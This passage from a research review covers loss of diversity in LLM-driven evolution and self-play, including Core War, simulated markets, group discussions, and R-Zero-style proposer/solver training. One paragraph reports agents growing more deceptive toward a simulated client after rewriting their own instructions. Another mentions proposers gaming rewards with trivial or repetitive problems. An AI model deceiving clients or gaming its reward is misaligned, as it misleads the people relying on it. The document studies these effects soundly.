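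where the sum runs over all steps and *A*ᵢ is 1 while warrior *i* is alive and 0 afterwards. In a duel, two warriors that both survive to the end score 1 each. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. No warrior can score more than 2 in a duel, however good it is. Kumar and colleagues averaged each result over 20 battles with different starting positions, because small changes can reverse an outcome.

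OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, wrote all the new warriors and changes to existing ones. Early trials with larger models brought no significant improvement. The model received a short Redcode manual. For a mutation, it also received the parent program and a request to change it in ways that could improve its performance. Within each round, a type of archive called MAP-Elites kept the best warrior found for each combination of the number of processes started and the amount of memory touched.

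### Specialists and generalists

In a single-round experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 fixed, human-written programs, using 1,000 search steps per warrior. Together, these specialists beat 89.1% of the human programs and beat or tied 96.3%, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. Evolution helped a great deal. Warriors that the language model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7% of the human programs, and sets of eight attempts together beat 22.1%.

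The 96.3% figure is weak evidence of variety. If every specialist beat only its own target, together they would beat all 294 programs, while each would beat about 0.3% of them. The specialists had some skill beyond their targets, but most opponents exposed weaknesses that training had never tested.

The longer runs put more pressure on those weaknesses. After each round, Kumar and colleagues tested the champion against 317 human-written programs held back for testing. They define a champion's generality as the share of these programs it beats or ties. Average generality rose over the rounds for every length of history they tried. One champion beat 80.1% of the test programs and beat or tied 84.5%, but they picked it as an example of a strong warrior, so it isn't typical.

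*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit in a three-a-side game of capture the flag at sea. Language models rewrote whole strategy programs, and each new champion joined the pool of opponents. The best version won 74.3% of its games against opponents it had met in training and 61.7% against unfamiliar ones. The strongest rival method, which never added its champions to the pool, won 78.0% against familiar opponents but only 34.2% against unfamiliar ones.

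Besides using a growing pool of past champions, Li and colleagues' method replayed promising candidates many more times and gave extra weight to the opponent that caused the most trouble. They tested these features by removing one at a time, with a single run for each. A combined score for wins and margins fell from 0.521 to 0.450 without the past champions and to 0.385 without the extra games. Past champions probably helped, but they don't account for the whole gap. The experiment didn't measure diversity, so it supports only the finding that changing opponents can produce more general strategies.

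### Behaviour converges while code does not

Kumar and colleagues compared runs by describing each champion in two ways. Its phenotype is the list of its fitness scores in duels with each of 317 test programs. Its genotype is an embedding of its source code, a list of numbers computed by another model so that similar texts get similar lists. For each round, they measured how widely the 96 runs' champions were spread in phenotype and in genotype.

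The spread of phenotypes across separate runs fell over the rounds, while the spread of genotypes stayed roughly constant. Within each run, the champions' phenotypes also changed less and less. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this slowing, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition than the one before. They did not expect the phenotypes in separate runs to become more alike. They compare this to convergent evolution in biology, such as insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

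No program passed from one run to another, so one lineage can't have taken over all the runs. The constant spread of genotypes also makes it unlikely that the runs settled on one standard program. The embeddings contain information about performance, since a linear model that used only the embeddings explained about 44% of the variation in generality. But an embedding may also reflect labels and comments, which have no effect in battle. Two champions can have different embeddings and still work in much the same way.

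The convergence is weak. It does not appear in every run and is visible only in statistics across many runs. Kumar and colleagues fit the fall in spread with a logarithmic curve, in which each further drop of the same size takes several times as many rounds as the one before. For example, if the spread fell by one unit between rounds 1 and 3, it would fall by another unit between rounds 3 and 9, and by one more between rounds 9 and 27. On this curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

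Kumar and colleagues averaged 1,920 of the archives and found the highest scores among warriors that started many processes and touched little memory. An opponent has to kill every process to win, so having many is a good defence. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread through more of the memory did better. These averages mix scores earned against different opponents, so Kumar and colleagues treat them only as a rough guide to where the runs were heading.

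### Longer histories and the role of the archive

Kumar and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among sets of three champions. The number of cycles fell by 77% when each new warrior faced up to ten past champions instead of one. This drop would be expected if warriors that lost old skills did worse against the larger set of opponents.

More ties could also have reduced the count, because a tie between any two of the three champions breaks a cycle. Greater similarity among the champions could have reduced it too. Similar champions should form fewer cycles, because contests among similar agents tend towards a ranking, as Cebra and Strang showed. The 77% fall is good evidence that cycling became rarer, but it doesn't show why.

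When Kumar and colleagues replaced the archive with a version that kept only the single best warrior, the champions' fitness dropped, especially in later rounds. Keeping varied candidates within a round thus helped the search find strong champions, even while the champions of separate runs were becoming more alike. Because this test measured fitness, it does not show whether the archive speeds up or slows down the convergence between runs.

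### Other explanations for the convergence

Agents' scores can vary less as they approach an upper limit. Suppose two champions each beat half the test programs, and whether one beats a program is independent of whether the other does. They will get the same result against 50% of the programs. If each beats 80%, still independently, they will get the same result against 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, even though their methods are no more alike.

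For weak programs, the effect is reversed. Two champions that each beat 28% of the test programs get the same result against about 60% of them, so improving from 28% to 50% would make the champions look less alike. The upper limit can therefore explain convergence only among champions that already win more than half their duels.

Differences in difficulty among the test programs strengthen the objection, because strong champions will tend to lose to the same hard opponents. In a strictly transitive contest, any two champions with the same rating have identical phenotypes, however they fight. The measure used by Kumar and colleagues doesn't separate champions that use the same strategy from champions that are equally strong. Comparing champions of equal generality from early and late rounds would help distinguish the two, as would comparing what the warriors do in memory.

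The language model may also have pushed all the runs in the same direction, because it wrote every change. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a language model to mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, so there was no selection. To track the program's form, they reduced each version to a skeleton that keeps the loops and branches but leaves out the specific actions, directions and tests.

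In 87% of 150 such chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons. A conventional mutation method, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, produced about 143. A prompt asking for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 skeletons over 30 repeats, while one asking for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. Across the seven models tested, the number of skeletons ranged from 1 to 225.

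Language models can thus make programs alike without any competition. But Gurkan and colleagues saw the code itself converge, whereas in Core War the code stayed varied and the behaviour converged. Rewriting everything into a few templates would not by itself produce the Core War pattern. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection may sometimes hide structural convergence instead of preventing it. The two measures also differ, because an embedding can separate two programs that have the same basic structure. Gurkan and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1 mini or measure behaviour.

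A model bias towards a few strategies, each written in many ways, would fit the Core War results better, because behaviour would converge while code stayed varied. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, provide some evidence that individual models have such preferences. They ran the Digital Red Queen code with four language models and measured the share of the archive's behaviour cells that each arrangement filled. Four parallel searches that used different models and exchanged champions filled 80.6% of the cells. Four that all used the same model filled 59.0%, and one longer search with a single model filled 63.0%.

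All three arrangements made about the same total number of calls to language models, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. The exchanged champions were also more useful when the models differed. In that case, 42% to 48% of them filled cells that were empty in the receiving search, compared with 9% to 35% when all the searches used the same model. Donaghy and Rastogi ran few repeats and did not measure convergence between runs, but their result makes it plausible that part of the similarity in the original experiment came from using a single language model to write the programs.

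The opponents are another possible cause of the convergence. In the first round, each run's only opponent was a different human-written program. By the tenth, that program was one of ten opponents, and the same language model had written the other nine. The runs may have faced increasingly similar opponents, which can lead separate learners to the same answer. Competition would then still contribute to the convergence, but the result would not show that Core War has a single best style of play.

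Programs' code can also become more varied as they compete. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had language models revise their programs between rounds of head-to-head contests. For BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid, they compared the programs that a model wrote in ten repeats of the same match-up. The programs generally became less similar with each round. But all the repeats began with the same starter code, so even aimless edits would have made the programs less similar. The Core War runs began with different programs, which may be why their code showed no such trend. Yang and colleagues compared only the text of the programs, so the programs' behaviour could still have converged.

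The Core War study shows that results against a fixed panel can become more alike across independent runs while the code stays varied, but not how much of the effect comes from competition. A further experiment that chose each champion at random would show what the language model does by itself. Another that ran just as many rounds against a fixed, varied set of opponents would show whether the opponents need to change to produce the effect.

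### Selection and chance in a simulated market

A later experiment included the first kind of control. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of 20 agents over 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

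Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one) they produced. In the other, tokens were free, but a wrong answer cost 500 units. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt for the new agent. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results.

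A third condition had no money. Two randomly chosen agents left in each round, and rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents took their places. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times and traced every agent back to one of the 20 founders. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

| | Charged per token | Rewarded for accuracy | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding lineages left at the end | 1.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
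| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 93% | 47% | 32% |
| Agents replaced per round | 1.99 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37%, 10% | 37%, 94% | 38%, 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 309, 160 | 312, 443 | 310, 383 |

The token market and the condition without selection replaced agents at almost the same rate, so they can be compared fairly. Without selection, random replacement eliminated an average of 13.3 of the 20 founding lineages. The token market, which selected for short answers, eliminated 18.7. About seven-tenths of the loss in the token market would therefore have occurred without selection. Selection eliminated most of the remaining lineages, leaving only one in eight of the ten runs.

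The accuracy market replaced far fewer agents than the condition without selection, so their counts of surviving lineages can't be compared directly. When parents are chosen at random in a population of 20, the number of founders with living descendants after *e* replacements is roughly 1/(1/20 + *e*/380). The condition without selection had about 48 replacements per run, for which the formula gives about 6 lineages, close to the observed 6.7. The accuracy market had about 19 replacements, for which the formula gives about 10 lineages, but only 5.1 survived. Selection for accuracy therefore also removed many lineages, although the raw counts make it look almost neutral.

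The payment rules explain the difference in turnover. An agent in the accuracy market breaks even if it is right 80% of the time. By the end, the average agent was right 94% of the time, so few went bankrupt once the population had adapted. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, but the average was still 160 in the last round. Most agents were still losing money, so replacements continued and the leading lineage's share kept growing. How fast lineages disappear therefore depends on both which trait selection favours and how long it keeps removing agents.

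The token market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy, so the fall in accuracy was a side effect of selecting for short answers. This selection favoured prompts that suppressed the working, such as "You are a silent calculator". Across all the agents, those that wrote more also tended to be right more often, with a correlation of 0.82.

Accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% without any selection. This change was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it may mean that the language model tends to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. The same concern applies to Core War, where one model also wrote all the changes. Here, the condition without selection provides a baseline for judging the effect of this tendency.

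The lineage counts do not measure variety of behaviour, especially here, where the model rewrites the prompt at every replacement. Each run's average behaviour depended strongly on the payment rule. Every run in the token market ended with lower accuracy and shorter answers than any run in the accuracy market.

The agents also never play each other. They solve the same problem separately, and none can change another's balance. They compete only to rank among the five most profitable agents, from which the prompts for new agents come. The experiment therefore separates selection from chance, but it can't show what effect adapting opponents would have. Such opponents might keep more lineages alive by beating whichever strategy became common, as in rock-paper-scissors.

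### Groups that become alike without rivals

Language-model agents can also produce similar work without competition or selection. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a joint research proposal, with no winners or losers and no agents replaced through selection. They collected more than 10,000 proposals on 20 topics, with 50 separate discussions per topic in each setting.

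They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten copies of one proposal would score 1, and ten completely different proposals would score 10. Groups of agents that played early-career researchers working as equals scored 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, although a language-model judge rated their proposals somewhat higher for quality. Groups with a senior leader produced proposals that clustered about as tightly as those from groups with no assigned roles.

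Seniority alone did not cause the narrowing. When all the agents spoke as equals, those in senior roles produced more variety than those in junior ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to expertise combined with hierarchy, and more generally to agents influencing one another during discussion. Larger groups helped little. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

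Discussions began with more variety when agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's. Splitting the group into subgroups led to a later recovery in variety and more sustained criticism. These results suggest that communication itself can make agents alike, a mechanism that neither the Core War runs nor the market allowed.

The shared model mattered here too. Groups that used GPT-5.1 tended to stay within a narrow range of ideas under all the roles and arrangements that Chen and colleagues tried. The spread of ideas grew over time within a single discussion, but proposals from separate discussions remained similar. The study compares ways of organising a group and does not follow a population over generations, so its "diversity collapse" means that some arrangements produced less variety than others, not that variety fell from an earlier level and stayed low.

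Competition can also push different agents in the same direction without making them more alike. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents bid for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent was told its true abilities, but the client saw only what the bidders claimed. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Another language model, GPT-4o, played the client and checked the bids for deception.

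When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, all six models made deceptive claims in a larger share of their turns after the rewrite. GPT-5's share rose from 64% to 78%, for example, and Grok-4's from 36% to 48%. The average rose from 48% to 63%, but the gap between the most and least deceptive models barely changed, going from 28 to 30 percentage points. The experiment did not measure the diversity of strategies. It also covered only one round of rewriting, and later rounds could have brought the models closer together or driven them further apart.

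## What goes wrong when one language model sets problems for another?

When one language model sets problems for another, the problems can become repetitive and the second model can stop improving. Much of the evidence comes from *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a training method for mathematics that aims to improve a model's reasoning without any problems or answers written by people. One model, the proposer, sets problems for another, the solver, much as the tests challenged the sorting networks in Hillis's experiment. Unlike Hillis's computer, which could check whether a list was in order, R-Zero has no independent check on its answers.

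### The R-Zero loop

R-Zero starts with two copies of one language model, a proposer (which Huang and colleagues call the Challenger) and a solver. Each iteration has three stages:

1. The proposer learns while the solver stays fixed. It writes questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the proposer earns most when half the answers agree.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the official one. R-Zero keeps the question if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
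3. The solver trains on these questions while the proposer stays fixed. It earns 1 for matching the official answer and 0 otherwise.

Both models learn by sampling several outputs, comparing their rewards and making the above-average ones more likely. This resembles the replicator equation, with kinds of question in place of strategies.

Let *s* be the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is

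min(*s*, 1 − *s*) − (questions in the same cluster)/(questions in the batch),

with a minimum of zero. A cluster is a group of questions with similar wording, as judged by BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short phrases two texts share. This is how later papers write the first term. Huang and colleagues' own formula, 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, is exactly twice as large, so the repetition penalty counts for half as much.

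Suppose a question asks how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3, 19 of 5 and 6 of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Five of the solver's ten answers are 46, three are 52 (which counts the 6 shared numbers twice) and two are 47 (which includes 100), so *s* is 0.5. In a batch of 100 with no similar question, the proposer earns 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49.

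If five answers were 52 and only three were 46, the reward would be the same, but the solver would then train towards the wrong answer. The reward depends only on how the answers divide:

| Answers that match the most common one | min(*s*, 1 − *s*) | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 | no |
| 9 of 10 | 0.1 | no |
| 7 of 10 | 0.3 | yes |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 of 10 | 0.3 | yes |
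| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | no |

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on seven sets of mathematics problems. Its average score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over the first three iterations of the loop, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first iteration. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the larger model's score from 49.1 to 45.8, which suggests that variety within a batch helps.

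The official answers also got worse. Using Google's Gemini as the judge, Huang and colleagues found that 71% were right in the 4B model's first iteration and 42% in its fourth. They doubt that wrong answers fully explain the models' decline, because the smallest model began to get worse when about 71% of its official answers were right, while the 4B model still improved when only 49% were right. They suggest that a loss of diversity, or a model amplifying its own biases, may be a deeper cause, but they did not test this. A small model may also tolerate fewer wrong answers.

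### How a few templates can satisfy the reward

Suppose the proposer has found five question templates that each reliably split the solver's answers in half. If each template fills a fifth of every batch, its questions receive a repetition penalty of 0.2 and a net reward of 0.3. A new kind of question on which seven of ten answers agree would receive slightly less than 0.3, even if it were the only one of its kind in the batch. Training therefore favours the five templates. With Huang and colleagues' doubled first term, the same happens with only three templates, because each receives 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, while the new question receives just under 0.6.

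The penalty rewards rarity, as a minority game does, and it stops a single recognisable template from taking over. But it only compares wording within the current batch, so the proposer can reuse a template in the next batch without being penalised. If the proposer can reword a template enough to keep the copies out of the same cluster, that template can fill a whole batch with almost no penalty.

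Once the solver has learned the templates, its answers should agree, and the proposer should no longer be rewarded for using them. A proposer that still writes many kinds of question could shift towards harder ones. But one that almost always uses the same few templates would get zero reward for nearly everything it writes, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. This is disengagement, and an earlier loss of variety would have made it more likely.

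*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the underlying problem is a difference between games and language. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who wins, so a player can remain hard to beat only by playing well. No such rules determine whether a question in English is hard. The solver's answers may differ because the question needs insight, is ambiguously worded or has no answer, and the reward is the same in each case.

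This explains why bad questions can earn a reward, but it is a weaker explanation of why questions become alike. Competitors can converge even under exact rules, as Hotelling's sellers do, and questions can become alike even when a computer checks the answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, ran self-play on programming tasks, where running the code gives the correct result. The proposer's problems still collapsed into a few patterns, and the solver got worse. They also say that the proposer in an earlier system of this kind tended to write programs that return their input unchanged.

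### Blocking random words

Dineen and colleagues ran a version of R-Zero for five iterations with the 4B model and with an 8B model. Nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second iterations. In the 4B run, the solver's average agreement with its own most common answer jumped from 0.50 to 0.86. In the 8B run it rose from 0.71 to 0.92, so the typical question was too easy to earn the proposer any reward. By the last iteration, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions fell in the range that the solver trains on. This looks more like disengagement than like a proposer that keeps collecting rewards from a few reliable templates.

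When asked for competition mathematics, the 8B proposer wrote questions such as how many batches it takes to bake 60 cookies with five trays of 12. Standard lexical measures did not detect the stagnation. Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording among the questions, stayed flat throughout, as did the share of questions that differed clearly from all earlier ones. The stagnation did appear in the questions' Vendi score and in their epiplexity, which estimates how much a model can learn from them.

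Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary. A language model writes by choosing one token at a time from a fixed list. For each batch, the method makes a new random selection from this list, keeping each token with a probability of 75% or 85% and blocking the rest. It always keeps the few tokens that the output format needs. If a template depends on 20 particular tokens, all of them remain available in only 0.3% of batches at the 75% setting, or 3.9% at the 85% setting. The proposer can still paraphrase the template, but it can't keep using the same wording.

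The table gives the solver's average score on six sets of mathematics problems after five iterations, over three runs. The last two rows are for existing methods that Dineen and colleagues applied to the proposer for comparison. These methods limit how quickly training narrows a model's choice of tokens.

| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero loop, no mask | 38.3 | 39.4 |
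| Mild mask (85% of tokens kept) | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Strong mask (75% kept) | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| Entropy control, KL-Cov | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| Entropy control, Clip-Cov | 38.7 | 41.5 |

The strong mask helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. Dineen and colleagues attribute this to capacity, since a larger model has more ways to write around a missing token. Applying the strong mask only while training the 8B proposer gave 41.8, and applying it only while writing the solver's questions gave 42.2, so both stages contributed. Simply making the proposer's choices more random failed because the proposer could no longer produce enough valid questions.

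More than four-fifths of the 8B model's average gain of 4.4 points came from three small tests, one with 40 problems and two with 30. On these, the masked run solved about eight more problems out of 100 than the unmasked one. On the three large tests, with 500 to 1,319 problems each, the average gain was 1.5 points, and one score fell. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

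The mask did not always help. It lowered the score from 38.8 to 37.4 when an 8B proposer wrote questions for a 4B solver. With or without the mask, the loop did not consistently improve a small model already trained to follow instructions.

The mask seems mainly to have raised the starting level of diversity. After one iteration, the 8B proposer's questions had a Vendi score of 40.0 without the mask and 51.1 with it. For all five iterations pooled, the scores were 42.2 and 57.2, so about three-quarters of the final gap was already present after the first iteration. Without the mask, four more iterations added the equivalent of only about two new kinds of question.

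### Repetition across iterations and behind new wording

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that new questions in their R-Zero runs increasingly resembled those from earlier iterations, even though the penalty for repetition within a batch fell over time, which would normally suggest growing variety. They call this a "diversity illusion" and distinguish two forms. The proposer may avoid repeating itself within a batch but reuse questions from earlier iterations, or it may write differently worded questions that call for the same skill.

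Three questions from different iterations all ask for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Three others ask for the smallest *n* such that *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 are divisible, respectively, by 3, 4 and 5, by 5, 7 and 11, or by 3, 5 and 7. Their answers are different (3, 20 and 54), but the same method solves all three.

Li and colleagues say that BLEU can miss repetition when questions are reworded this way. Their examples support this only in part. Under the standard formula, two of the "MATHEMATICS" questions have a BLEU score of about 0.63, and two of the divisibility questions have a score of about 0.7. R-Zero clusters questions together when their similarity is above about 0.5, so it would catch both pairs within a batch. It misses them because it never compares questions from different iterations. There is better evidence that wording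 can hide repetition in a third example, where two stories about painting houses lead to similar counting problems.

OpenAI's GPT-4o measured repetition across iterations by comparing new questions with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. The opposite trends are more informative than the levels, which are high partly because GPT-4o was told to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same core technique, such as the quadratic formula, and to prefer "duplicate" when in doubt.

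R-Diverse changes the R-Zero loop in two ways. The first is an archive of earlier questions, which adds a penalty for similarity to the past. With similarity measured on a scale where identical questions score 1, the penalty is

½ × (highest similarity to any stored question − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity to all of them − 0.25),

where a negative bracket counts as zero. A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, half the most it could earn for difficulty. The first part discourages near-copies, while the second pushes the proposer away from areas it has already covered heavily. The archive also supplies 30% of the solver's training questions, so that the solver keeps practising old skills.

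The second change is to compare solutions instead of wording. A separate language model translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names such as *x*. Another model turns the program into a list of numbers, and the system compares these lists. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs becomes the equations *x* + *y* = 35 and 2*x* + 4*y* = 94. A puzzle about motorcycles and cars with 35 vehicles and 94 wheels gives the same program. R-Diverse uses this comparison within batches and against the archive.

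With these changes, the 4B model's average mathematics score rose in every iteration, from 42.6 before training to 52.6 after five. R-Zero reached 49.1 after three iterations but fell to 42.9 after five, almost its starting score. With the 8B model, R-Diverse reached 56.5, compared with 53.1 for R-Zero after five iterations.

Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 4B model.

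| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.6 |
| No highest-similarity penalty | 50.6 |
| No average-similarity penalty | 50.6 |
| Neither of these penalties | 49.9 |
| No old questions in the solver's training | 51.2 |
| No archive penalties and no old questions | 49.6 |
| No comparison of solution programs | 50.5 |

Removing the whole archive mechanism lowers the score by 3.0 points, the largest drop in this table. But every reduced version still scores far above R-Zero's 42.9. If these are all scores after five iterations, either the archive or the comparison of programs can prevent most of R-Zero's decline by itself.

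The smaller differences are uncertain because Li and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs. In the full version, the score on one 30-problem test rose from 2.2 to 16.0 between the second and fourth iterations. That change alone moves a seven-test average by about 2 points, roughly as much as removing the comparison of programs does.

### How far the two papers agree

Both papers find that R-Zero's own penalty doesn't stop its proposer from repeatedly producing much the same questions. Dineen and colleagues describe a proposer that stops changing after the second iteration, while Li and colleagues describe one that cycles back to earlier kinds of question. Rising similarity to past questions fits both accounts, since it could occur whether the proposer returned to old questions or simply kept producing them.

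The two papers' scores can't be compared directly, even for the same model.

| | Dineen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the solver trains to match | the proposer's own | the solver's most common |
| Mathematics tests | six | seven |
| 4B model before training | 30.1 | 42.6 |
| 4B after five iterations of R-Zero | 38.3 | 42.9 |
| 8B model before training | 38.9 | 49.2 |
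| 8B after five iterations of R-Zero | 39.4 | 53.1 |

The untrained 4B model's score differs by more than 12 points between the papers because they test it differently. The papers also find opposite patterns across model sizes. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, R-Zero left the 4B model 8.2 points above its starting score and the 8B model only 0.5 points above. In Li and colleagues' runs, the 4B model gained 0.3 points and the 8B model gained 3.9. How badly R-Zero fails, and for which size of model, therefore depends on details of the set-up.

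Implementations differ in where they get the official answer to each question. R-Zero as published and R-Diverse use the solver's most common answer, while Dineen and colleagues use the answer that the proposer supplies with its question. In their unmasked 8B run, an outside model judged 81% of the proposer's answers correct in the first iteration and 38% in the fifth. Their unmasked loop is a fair control for their mask, but it isn't quite the same as the original R-Zero.

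### Wrong answers as a rival explanation

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of which problems enter the training set matters most. They trained a 4B model to write short Python programs and predict their output. A strict filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three reward combinations they tried. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations they tried, including one that checked both models against the true output.

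Without the filter, a solver rewarded when its answers agreed with each other soon gave the same wrong answer every time, which earned it the full reward. A solver rewarded for true outputs also failed, but because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output could vary from run to run. In a second task, where every program had exactly one output, the solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting level without a filter, while the other still got worse. So a trustworthy reward can prevent a breakdown if the problems are unambiguous.

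Pu and colleagues observed a collapse in accuracy but did not measure the variety of problems. Even with the filter, progress stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training set, and the solver had little left to learn from the problems already there. They conclude that the proposer has a limited ability to produce new problems. Filtering out bad problems therefore seems to be a separate task from finding new ones.

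Dineen and colleagues also show how disagreement can hide mistakes. In one of their examples, John has 50 dollars and spends 10 on ice cream. The proposer gives 50 as the amount left, while all ten solver answers are 40. Dineen and colleagues say such questions earn the maximum reward, but under their stated formula, a question with ten matching answers earns nothing and is never used to train the solver. The formula does not filter out the proposer's mistakes when only some of the solver's answers agree.

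Several later papers try to separate hard questions from bad ones. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) warns that a model supervising itself can converge on confidently wrong answers, and uses disagreement among several solvers instead. *INFUSER* (2026) compares a strong solver with a weak one, because a question that only the strong solver can answer is probably hard but sound. Over its first 30 training steps, both solvers got fewer questions right while the gap between them grew from 5.0 to 11.9 percentage points. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's reward and repetition penalty but guides new questions with a record of why the solver failed.

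A software flaw can also reduce variety. *Break Step* (2026) studied language models trained repeatedly on their own output, without separate proposers and solvers. Seven models quickly lost lexical diversity when every generation reused the same random seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" choices. With independent seeds and nothing else changed, all seven kept their diversity, scoring at least 0.98, compared with 0.045 to 0.38 when the seed was reused. The result may not carry over to R-Zero, but the same check would be easy to run there.

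None of this later work settles the dispute. In November 2026, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* still listed the collapse of task diversity as an open problem for subjects with no outside checker.

### Did greater variety cause the better scores?

A diversity method may change other things besides diversity, so a higher score after adding one doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement. At 8B, the strong mask raised the number of questions in the useful range of difficulty from 510 to 1,408. An outside model judged the answers to 325 of these to be correct, compared with 163 without the mask. The solver therefore had about twice as many good problems, as well as more varied ones.

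The 4B results help separate the effect of variety from that of the number of correct problems. The strong mask also increased variety at this size, even when Dineen and colleagues counted only correct problems. But the number of correct problems barely changed, from 275 to 269, and the solver's score fell. Across the two model sizes, the score followed the number of correct problems more closely than it followed variety. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they show that more variety isn't enough by itself to raise the score.

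The entropy-control methods also suggest that some of the improvement may come from steadier training of the proposer. They raised the 8B solver's score by about 2 points, roughly half the strong mask's gain, even though the length, vocabulary and other surface features of the questions stayed within 2% of the unmasked run.

The best evidence that the questions themselves matter is a transfer test. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from four 8B runs, kept those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on questions from the masked run averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the unmasked run and 39.4 and 37.5 for the two entropy-control methods. This rules out wrong official answers and the live interaction between proposer and solver as explanations for the difference, but not the number of questions. Dineen and colleagues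 don't describe making the sets equal in size, and each model trained for three passes over its set, so a larger set also meant more training.

R-Diverse has a similar problem. Its ablations show that penalising similarity helps, but the method also has the solver practise old questions, which added 1.4 points without requiring the proposer to write anything new. Without the archive penalties, old questions added only about 0.3 points, which suggests that they mainly stop the solver from forgetting as the questions change.

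A more direct test would give identical solvers the same number of verified problems, matched for difficulty, and vary only how many skills the problems require. If the solver with the more varied set did better over several runs, diversity would be a reasonable explanation for the gain.

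## When does a loss of diversity do harm?

A loss of diversity does harm if the surviving agents later meet opponents or partners that the lost strategies would have prepared them for, or if training still needed those strategies to find better ones. Otherwise, agents may be alike because they have all found a good answer. The Core War champions got better at beating unfamiliar programs while their results became more alike across runs. Results within a population can't distinguish harmful losses from harmless ones, because they don't cover opponents that have disappeared from it.

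### When one strategy beats all the others

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw, dynamite, that beat the other three. Once a population always threw dynamite, the loss of the other throws would do no harm, because no throw could beat dynamite.

Losing the ordinary throws earlier, before a learner has found dynamite, could do harm. For example, a learner might always settle for the weakest strategy that beats its current opponents. If it plays only against its own latest version, it cycles through the three ordinary throws and never needs dynamite. If its opponents include one player of each ordinary throw, all three throws average zero against that group. Only dynamite beats the group, so the learner has to find it. This learner needs the ordinary throws among its opponents until it finds dynamite, even though they are useless afterward. A learner that found dynamite by luck wouldn't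 need them.

### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that many games people play for enjoyment have a structure like this. The height of the spinning top represents skill, and its width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at medium skill. It narrows towards the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and towards the peak, where skill matters more than style.

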